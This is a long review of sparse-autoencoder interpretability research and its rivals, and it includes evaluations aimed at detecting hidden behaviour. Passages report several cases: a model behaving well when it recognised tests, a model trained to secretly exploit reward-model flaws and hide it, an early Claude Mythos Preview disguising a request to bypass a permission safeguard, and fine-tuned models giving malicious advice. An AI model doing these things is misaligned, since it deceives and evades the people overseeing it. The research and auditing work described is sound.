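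The statement's main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction associated with awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Nanda (2025) used the same example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the new approach.

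The problem was real and important, so the example is better evidence for simple methods than a contest on an artificial benchmark would be. But Lindsey's team already knew which concept it wanted to remove, so the case doesn't test whether a method can discover unknown concepts either. Steering may also make a model behave worse through side effects unrelated to the removed concept, and according to the statement, researchers must check for these.

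The team still credited SAEs with discoveries. Researchers had used them, for example, to show that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and to help find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for finding things nobody has thought of, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. The question-mark latent and SAEs' worse results in the probing comparison both fit this conclusion.

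### Replies to the new approach

In the comments on Google DeepMind's statement, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that demanding a practical payoff in advance steers people away from important science. He said that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. The interpretability researcher David Bau responded to the statement with an essay, *In Defense of Curiosity*.

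SAEs don't fully support either side. Curiosity about superposition produced a method that led to real discoveries, but researchers then spent more than a year improving it before they knew what it was good for. The statement allowed for curiosity-driven exploration, but recommended limiting each one to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the findings.

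A 2026 essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objected that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and must then compete with methods that don't. Work that scores best on the chosen measure survives, even if other work explained more. This is a danger for methods like SAEs, which could help people understand a model and still do worse than other methods on every classification task. DeepMind had partly anticipated the problem by accepting tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting how a small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. These tasks are harder to design than classification tests, so researchers may still prefer classification.

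Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for explaining the change publicly, since most people change direction quietly. But Hendrycks thought anyone could have foreseen this outcome, and blamed the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability partly on a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah of Anthropic.

This is an unusually direct accusation of deference to prestige. Hendrycks had been sceptical well before the negative results, and had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety. But the comment included no evidence about why individual researchers had chosen the field, and many readers disagreed with it. Hendrycks had doubted mechanistic interpretability as a whole, so his early scepticism doesn't show that anyone could have predicted which of its methods would disappoint.

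### Gemma Scope 2

On 22 December 2025, three weeks after publishing its new approach, the team released an even larger collection of SAEs. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, a base and a chat version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders for every layer and versions that work across several layers at once. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the work involved about 110 million gigabytes of stored data, more than five times the amount it gave for the first Gemma Scope.

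The team applied several lessons from the March post in this release. For the chat models, it took SAEs trained on general text and fine-tuned them on the models' own replies to users. It also used a new method, developed from an experiment in the same post, to discourage latents that are active too often.

These latents are often hard to interpret, but the usual interpretability scores can obscure this because they count every latent equally. Suppose an SAE has 990 latents that score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and ten that score 0.3 and are each active on 20%. The average score is 0.89. But about three latents are active on a typical token, and two of them are from the low-scoring ten. Weighting each latent by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.50.

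The usual sparsity penalties don't prevent this, because they limit only the average number of active latents. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. An added penalty on the squares of these frequencies is larger for the uneven pair, since 0.19² + 0.01² is about 0.036 and 0.1² + 0.1² is 0.02. In March the team had warned that such a penalty might just split a confusing latent into several less frequent ones, or remove latents that were meaningful after all.

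Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, which the March post had singled out as promising. This training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations reasonably well without the rest. That makes the SAE more likely to keep a general latent for "mammal" alongside a more specific one for "pig", which reduces absorption.

Taken literally, the March announcement is consistent with the release. The team had given lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs, not to using them or supplying them to others, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that position. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) presented the collection as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models carry out complicated tasks. Like the first Gemma Scope, it also meant that smaller groups did not have to train their own SAEs. Its focus on following computations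 through several layers also differs from the classification task on which SAEs had been outperformed.

The release fits less well with the claim that the field had over-invested in SAEs. In March the team had asked for SAEs that took fewer resources, but it then trained a far larger collection, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledged that the approach still took a lot of resources compared with steering or linear probes. They also developed new techniques, including a way to build the multi-layer versions from single-layer SAEs without repeating similar latents. A free collection makes SAEs more attractive to newcomers, whatever its creators think of the field's priorities. If the team built it because many people were already using SAEs, the method's popularity was helping to sustain itself.

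The team's research moved elsewhere. The posts in Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* from the first half of 2026 cover models that recognise tests, AI agents that compare models, and the effects of training on safety. None presents a new kind of SAE.

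## After March 2025: who kept using the method and who left

Google DeepMind's announcement provides a rough natural experiment on why other researchers used SAEs. If they had been following famous laboratories, many of them should have left too, whereas researchers following the evidence should have dropped SAEs only for the tasks at which linear probes had done better.

DeepMind published its evidence along with its decision, so it is hard to tell whether researchers who left were copying DeepMind or learning from the evidence. Anthropic, meanwhile, kept using SAEs. It had made the method famous, and a researcher inclined to copy the most prestigious group would probably have looked there first. Deference therefore predicts that DeepMind's admirers would leave and Anthropic's would stay, so almost any number of departures would fit. Better evidence is what researchers did with SAEs afterwards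 and whether they tried something simpler.

### Tracing a rhyme through the model

Anthropic published its attribution graphs in the same month as DeepMind's announcement, so the graphs can't have been a response to it. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal concepts that lead a model from a prompt to its answer. Anthropic built the graphs from transcoders because transcoders imitate the model's computation.

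*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the results. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before it began the second line. This suggests that Claude had chosen a rhyme in advance, and Anthropic's researchers found further support by changing the latents and watching the effect. When Claude added 36 and 59, one latent stood for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50, which together gave 95.

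Someone who already suspected that Claude planned its rhymes could have tested this by training a linear probe to predict the couplet's last word from the activation at the end of the first line. But a probe would not have led them to the odd route through the addition problem. A graph built from the model's own neurons is a closer rival, and it requires no trained dictionary. Arora and colleagues tried this in 2026, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as a warning that learned dictionaries are not the only faithful units for tracing a computation.

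### A contest to find a hidden objective

Anthropic's other project that month came closer to a fair test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The secret concerned reward models, which companies train to imitate human ratings and then use to train chatbots. The researchers wrote fake documents describing 52 flaws in these models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude on the documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide this. Claude also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of scoring well with reward models.

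| Team | What it could use | What happened | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | Found a latent for reward-model flaws | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Found a similar latent after questioning the model | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | Got hints from the model, then searched the data for keywords | 6 | 10 |
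| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the objective | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Of the teams that succeeded, the fastest and the slowest both had SAEs, and four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the methods. Access to the training data seems to have mattered more, because every team that had it succeeded.

Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read through the latents it activated. The useful latent came after almost 200 others. Marks and colleagues first thought the SAE had revealed information the model had but would not disclose. They then tried a simpler method, using a small, separate language model to rank the training documents by how close they were in meaning to the same sentence. One of the fake documents ranked 20th. This search does not use the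 model under investigation, so Team 1's latent may only have been responding to text about badly behaved AI.

SAEs did better when the researchers used examples of Claude's odd behaviour instead of descriptions. In one example, Claude listed materials for wedding rings and needlessly added gold's atomic number. A latent for reward-model flaws ranked 18th out of a million on that text, while searches using such examples usually failed. By then, however, the researchers knew what they were looking for. The teams had also trained their SAEs on data containing the fake documents, which outside auditors could not normally do. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability could help with such investigations in principle, but they would need more blind contests to know whether it does in practice.

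### Latents in the safety checks

By 2026 Anthropic was using SAEs to examine models before releasing them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February, described SAE latents as one of several "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The others included attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

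Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary, the company trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and found latents it labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that searched samples of training transcripts for latents connected with deception, distress, awareness of being tested and cheating on training tasks.

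In one incident, a safeguard stopped an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising the request. Latents for concealment and manipulation were active as it did so. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* treats this as a sign that the model was aware of being deceptive, even in episodes where its words left the matter unclear. That interpretation depends heavily on the latents' names. A latent that responds to descriptions of manipulation might also respond when a model is merely reasoning about a security rule. The model's own words support the interpretation in this incident, but the unclear episodes provide much less evidence to check it against.

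These reports assess models, not methods, and they don't settle whether a linear probe would have flagged the same transcripts. Deception and distress were concepts chosen in advance, and simpler methods had done well on concepts of that kind. The comparison would also have taken little extra work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to pick out groups of relevant latents, and a researcher can use such prompts to compute a direction from the difference in average activations. In the company's earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs had not improved on a direction computed this way.

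### Fewer latents to read

Anthropic's researchers also found SAEs awkward to use, writing in June 2026 that studying transcripts with them "continues to be unwieldy". If 50 latents are active on each token, a 1,000-token reply produces 50,000 values to interpret, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the activations over a whole conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages, which leaves about 50 latents for the entire reply. They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. An ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had latents for wrong answers to number puzzles.

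Claude Sonnet 4.6 then preferred the turn-averaged SAE's latents to the ordinary SAE's 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when identifying one turn among ten from the latents, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words.

The comparison was between two SAEs, so it doesn't show whether either is better than having a language model read the transcript. A language model could also notice that 95 contains a 9. Looking inside a model is most valuable when its activations contain information that its text doesn't, and neither score measures whether they do. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

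Anthropic was also developing a possible replacement. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, introduced a system in which one component turns an activation into a written description and another rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The system is still an autoencoder, but it uses ordinary text instead of a list of latents, so researchers don't have to work out what each latent means. On a couplet like the earlier one, its descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end on "rabbit".

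### OpenAI finds a villain

OpenAI returned to SAEs in June 2025 to investigate emergent misalignment. Other researchers had coined the term after they trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

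The OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o and used 44 test questions to compare the latents' activity before and after the harmful training. It then steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, and selected the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest was active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o malicious, and decreasing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

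This suggested that GPT-4o had learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, and that training it to give bad advice made it imitate villains more, so it behaved badly in other ways too. The team had not started with a "toxic persona" in mind, so they got both the hypothesis and a way to test it from the SAE.

The latent might also give early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared on that test only once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

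Wang and colleagues wrote that SAEs had let them make faster progress on their project than simpler methods based on activations. Working on a different model at about the same time, Soligo and colleagues found a direction without an SAE by taking the difference between average activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models behave better. An SAE therefore wasn't necessary to find a direction that controls the behaviour, though it added a set of more specific, readable parts, such as villainy and sarcasm. OpenAI's remedy, a short round of training on a few hundred harmless examples, didn't require an SAE either.

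OpenAI's team acknowledged how much easier its task was than a real investigation, because it already knew about the bad behaviour and had questions that reliably produced it. When the team ranked latents without those questions, using only the harmful training data, the four most relevant latents were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to read the list and recognise them.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, an academic group, later extended the result to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Using SAEs, they again found latents for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak characters. Steering with individual latents made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web pages for text related to these latents and found stories about villains and domination, which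 fits OpenAI's explanation.

### Goodfire closes its chat interface

Goodfire launched its chat interface in September 2024 with the post *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The company has since added a notice to the post, dated February 2026, that the interface and the API, which let other programs use the technology, "have been deprecated". The notice gives no reason.

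The interface's closure is only weak evidence against SAEs, because it was a free preview for a model that was almost two years old, and companies close previews for many reasons. Steering's weak performance may have contributed, since it had done badly in comparisons with prompting, and customers can usually change a chatbot's tone by asking it to.

Goodfire had meanwhile put SAEs to other uses. In January 2025 it released SAEs for two newer Llama models. The six people who announced them also co-wrote a paper on Evo 2, a DNA model. Peng and colleagues list that work among the promising uses of SAEs in biology. In late 2026 a Goodfire researcher argued for returning to individual neurons, but the withdrawal by itself is weak evidence that the company had lost confidence in SAEs.

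### Discovery, or a rescue after the fact?

Peng and colleagues argued in June 2025 that SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods at acting on known concepts but were especially good at discovering unknown ones, which could help explain these choices. In a probing or steering test, the researcher supplies the concept, for example by looking for text about dogs or making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, while a discovery task involves finding concepts the researcher hasn't specified.

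"Unknown" here can describe a familiar concept whose effect is not known. For example, a researcher may understand surprise but not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. The original hope of finding dangerous concepts nobody had imagined was more ambitious.

Their main example comes from a method by Movva and colleagues for finding out what predicts an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline:

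1. Convert each headline into a list of numbers with a language model and train an SAE on the lists.
2. Pick the latents that best predict clicks.
3. Have a language model describe those latents, which turns each into a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

A language model can then label headlines for the concept directly, and a statistical test can check the hypothesis without the SAE. This is the best part of the argument, because a latent that misses half the headlines about protests can still lead researchers to a correct hypothesis, even though it is a poor detector.

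According to Peng and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or picking predictive numbers without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Much of the earlier work lacked this kind of comparison with simpler methods. However, the people making the argument also made the comparison, since all five people who wrote *Position* had developed the method. Their other main example, the rhyming couplet, relied on transcoders, which they count as a kind of SAE.

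Finding unlabelled concepts had been part of the case for SAEs from early on, so the argument wasn't invented to save the method. But the distinction between known and unknown concepts came after most of the results it separates, so its fit with them is a weak test. The 2026 version of the paper also softened the argument. It dropped "not to act on known concepts" from the end of the original title, under which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) lists the paper, and added that results with known concepts were improving.

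A better test is whether SAEs later outperformed other methods at discovery. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent had to identify each model's hidden behaviour. The agent could always talk to the model, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time to see which helped.

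With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, and did not use the tested model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Aidan Ewart, who had co-written one of the two main SAE papers of 2023, was a co-author.

SAEs did help in some cases. With models trained in one particular way to be secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed it towards politics and regulation. But with each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. In another case, the SAE produced a useful clue about programming contests that the agent failed to follow up, so a more capable investigator might have done better.

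The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they had been trained on an ordinary Llama model. Goodfire released them in January 2025, before the models with hidden behaviours existed. In Anthropic's contest, by contrast, the teams trained SAEs on data that included the secret. The two results are compatible if SAEs are good at finding something that was in their training data but much worse at finding something new in a model that has changed since. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to inspect models with free SAEs, but less so for companies that can train their own.

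*AuditBench* therefore counts against the broad claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery, though Movva and colleagues' results still support a narrower one. How much a missed concept matters depends on the task. A social scientist who finds five good hypotheses about headlines loses little if the SAE missed a sixth. But someone checking a model for hidden dangers could overlook one if the SAE has no latent for it, and checking the concepts the SAE did find won't reveal the omission.

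The distinction also explains only some of the laboratories' choices. It fits DeepMind, which stopped trying to improve SAEs but kept using them to explore puzzling behaviour, and the first half of OpenAI's project, when the team knew the behaviour but not its cause. It does not explain why Anthropic used latents to monitor training for deception and distress, since the company already knew what it was looking for. Convenience may explain that choice better. A laboratory that has already trained an SAE has thousands of ready-made detectors, and may reasonably use them even if a purpose-built probe would be a little more accurate.

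### What academics worked on

The number of papers did not collapse after the announcement. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes more SAE studies from roughly the first nine months of 2026 than from all of 2025. Because of publication delay, those totals can't show how quickly people reacted. *Position*, for example, took about a year to go from preprint to conference.

Publication delays also make it easy to exaggerate a shift towards biology and vision after March 2025, because researchers were already using SAEs in both fields. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applied them to CLIP, a model that connects images with text, eight months before DeepMind's announcement. Its method finds latents in CLIP's representation of an image, names them by matching them to words, and builds an image classifier from the named concepts. In February 2025, other groups posted papers on SAEs for large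 vision models and protein models, and the Evo 2 paper also appeared. These uses may well have grown later, but DeepMind's departure was not the reason people took them up.

Researchers also kept designing new SAEs, though some were now trying to improve different things. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, started from the finding that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents. They added a penalty on large weights and trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three random starting points. With the penalty, the share of working latents common to all three SAEs, strictly defined, rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering with a latent had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%.

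The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents in the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would have learned much the same latents, but they did not try one. This simple baseline would show whether the penalty does more than reduce the dictionary to a better size.

Huang and colleagues tested whether latents stay active after a rewording that preserves the text's meaning. In a TopK SAE, a latent that barely ranks in the top k can drop out after a small change. In SAEs for GPT-2, a rare latent's chance of staying active after rewording fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when k rose from 32 to 128, because scores further down the ranking are closer together. The gap at the cutoff was tiny in 10% of cases with the smallest k and 54% with the largest.

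Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a researcher choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have picked the SAE with the least dependable rare latents. Rare latents are the main reason for training large dictionaries. Huang and colleagues then changed the training to keep the original latents ranked above their closest competitors after rewording, which raised the survival rate by nearly nine percentage points on new text. Their paper is both a criticism of SAEs and a new design, so it belongs in both categories of any count.

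A third group studied how latents affect a model's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent across many texts and recorded how the model's predictions changed each time. If a latent controls one concept, removing it should shift the predictions in roughly the same direction each time. It seldom did in any of the three SAE designs the group tested on Gemma-2-2B.

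Latents involved in recalling which country a city is in had fairly organised effects, though usually in several directions, while latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the text had scattered effects. The scatter makes sense, because a latent that helps with copying should promote whichever word the model has to copy. So a latent can have a clear description and matter to the model's answer but still be useless for steering, which may help explain why steering results had been so mixed.

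These three papers suggest that some academics were responding to evidence, since all three groups cite earlier criticism of SAEs and each worked on a particular fault. The papers also fit the explanation based on shared tools. The free models, SAEs and benchmarks remained available after DeepMind's decision, and two of the three groups used SAEBench. Career incentives may have contributed too, since each known fault was a possible subject for a paper.

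But three papers are not a representative sample, and papers about SAEs come mainly from people who kept using them. A student who read DeepMind's post and switched to another method would not show up in the survey's totals, whether the student had checked the experiments or only noticed who ran them.

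## 2026: some researchers return to studying neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed that a model's neurons were too hard to interpret. Anthropic reported at the start of its October 2023 paper that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons in modern language models and found them much easier to interpret than the 2023 ratings had suggested. If they are right, some of the work on SAEs addressed a smaller problem than researchers had thought.

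### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 30 January 2026) was the first of these papers and made the most direct comparison with SAEs. It compared how many neurons and how many SAE latents are needed to explain the same behaviour. The researchers worked at Transluce, a research organisation, and Stanford University, and Arora and Wu had also worked on AxBench.

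Their most important change was to use neurons as the baseline for judging SAE latents. Neurons sit in a part of each layer called the MLP, which computes one number for each neuron, then multiplies that list by a table of weights to get a shorter list, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies of circuits had compared SAE latents with entries of the shorter list, each of which mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. The step that switches neurons on or off acts on each one separately, which makes the model's concepts more likely to line up with neurons than with entries of the MLP's output.

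The team tested Llama 3.1 8B on a grammar task. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The team estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit, and replaced the others with their average values. For example, if the full model favours the right verb by 5 units, the model with every neuron set to its average value by 1, and the circuit alone by 4.6, then the circuit preserves (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 90%, of the preference. The team also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit's neurons with their average values, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

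The researchers chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from entries of the MLP's output, which closed much of the gap with SAEs. RelP, a better method of estimating contributions, closed the rest. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, and experiments with Gemma Scope supported the same conclusion.

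A small circuit can still be unreadable, so the team also repeated an experiment that Anthropic had done with transcoders. They tested the chat version of Llama on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron could usually make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

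This is good evidence that single neurons can carry out a readable step in a computation. It is weaker evidence that whole circuits are readable, because the team already knew Anthropic's categories when it picked 23 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cars, cats and retrained image models

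Wider excitement about neurons began in mid-October, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*.

The best-known example in *Zoom In* was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cars and cats share. If so, it detects a single feature that people had failed to recognise. *Zoom In* also reported that the neuron responds to cat legs, so the V shape would have to explain that too.

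A second example had led to the idea of superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata also retrained the image model. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He added later architectural improvements, designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with the original architecture, the deep layers were again hard to interpret.

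Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had broader neurons. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for each kind. The smallest versions did not have the neurons that most mixed unrelated concepts, as they should have if networks combine such concepts when they lack capacity.

These experiments are the best part of the essay because they change one suspected cause at a time. But they test image classifiers, and the results may not hold for language models. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were rare, and text probably contains many more rare concepts than the pictures used to train InceptionV1.

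Cammarata proposes that many apparently unrelated responses of neurons in language models come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

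### What the 90% estimate counts

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. The researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. Neurons in many modern models compute

SiLU(g) × u

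where g and u are two different weighted sums of the same input. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. If g is 3 and u is 2, the neuron's value is about 5.7. If u is −2 instead, the value is about −5.7. The model multiplies this value by a fixed output vector belonging to the neuron and adds the result to the residual stream, so the two poles push the model in opposite directions.

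A neuron with one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative therefore counts as two clean poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, the estimate would mean that about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one main function at each pole. The neurons in Anthropic's 2023 model could not have negative activations, so the two sets of ratings don't measure quite the same thing.

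The result also depends on the threshold below which raters ignore an activation. One of Cammarata's neurons responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one function at a high threshold and several related functions at a low one. Some of its other responses seemed unrelated because the researchers' tool had analyzed only the text before each activation. They then noticed that the next word was "boat".

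Cammarata describes the figure as a rough pointer, which he included because early readers wanted a number. A stricter rule can give a very different result. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's behaviour into single conditions that can each be proved wrong, then groups the conditions by meaning. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of this method found about five groups per neuron.

"Related" is the hardest word to define, since a rater who looks long enough can connect almost any two topics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns about this kind of mistake. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper argues that many interpretability methods share the problem Heap's team found with SAEs on random networks.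 A convincing test of the 90% estimate would mix neurons with random directions without telling the raters which were which.

By 16 October, 高 (2026) had left the caveats out of the headline *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, which announced that 99% of neurons were clearly visible. That is close to Cammarata's figure for one layer of an image model, but well above his main estimate for a language model.

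### Goodfire's measurements

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical results behind the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore seems to work almost as well without most of the weak activations, which are usually the hardest to explain.

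They then looked at what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, had already used circuits to separate a neuron's different uses without an SAE. Most of the neurons Goodfire studied had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

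Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the model only had to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text, so an overly broad description could still score well, as with SAE latents. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted values predicted from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

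An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), soon checked the first result on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It measured how many neurons each model needs on each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5%, down from 37.9%) but a larger number (about 286,000, up from about 14,000). The group also found that Goodfire had left out a block of neurons that is active on every token. With that block included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

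Someone who knew what every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model does would still have to follow 286,000 of them for each token. The study doesn't test whether each neuron has a single function, so it does less to contradict Cammarata's estimate than to show that a model with "clean" neurons could still be hard to understand in practice.

### Judging neurons by their effects

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme appeared on 23 November. In the first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire.

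One neuron in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John". It fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

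A neuron could also do the reverse, firing on one clear topic but promoting several unrelated words. Neither view is enough alone, because detecting a topic requires knowing what makes the neuron fire, and changing the model's answer requires knowing what the neuron adds.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out neurons that contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. Shone and Dunlap also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

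In their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons for each task, with no labelled examples and no extra training. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

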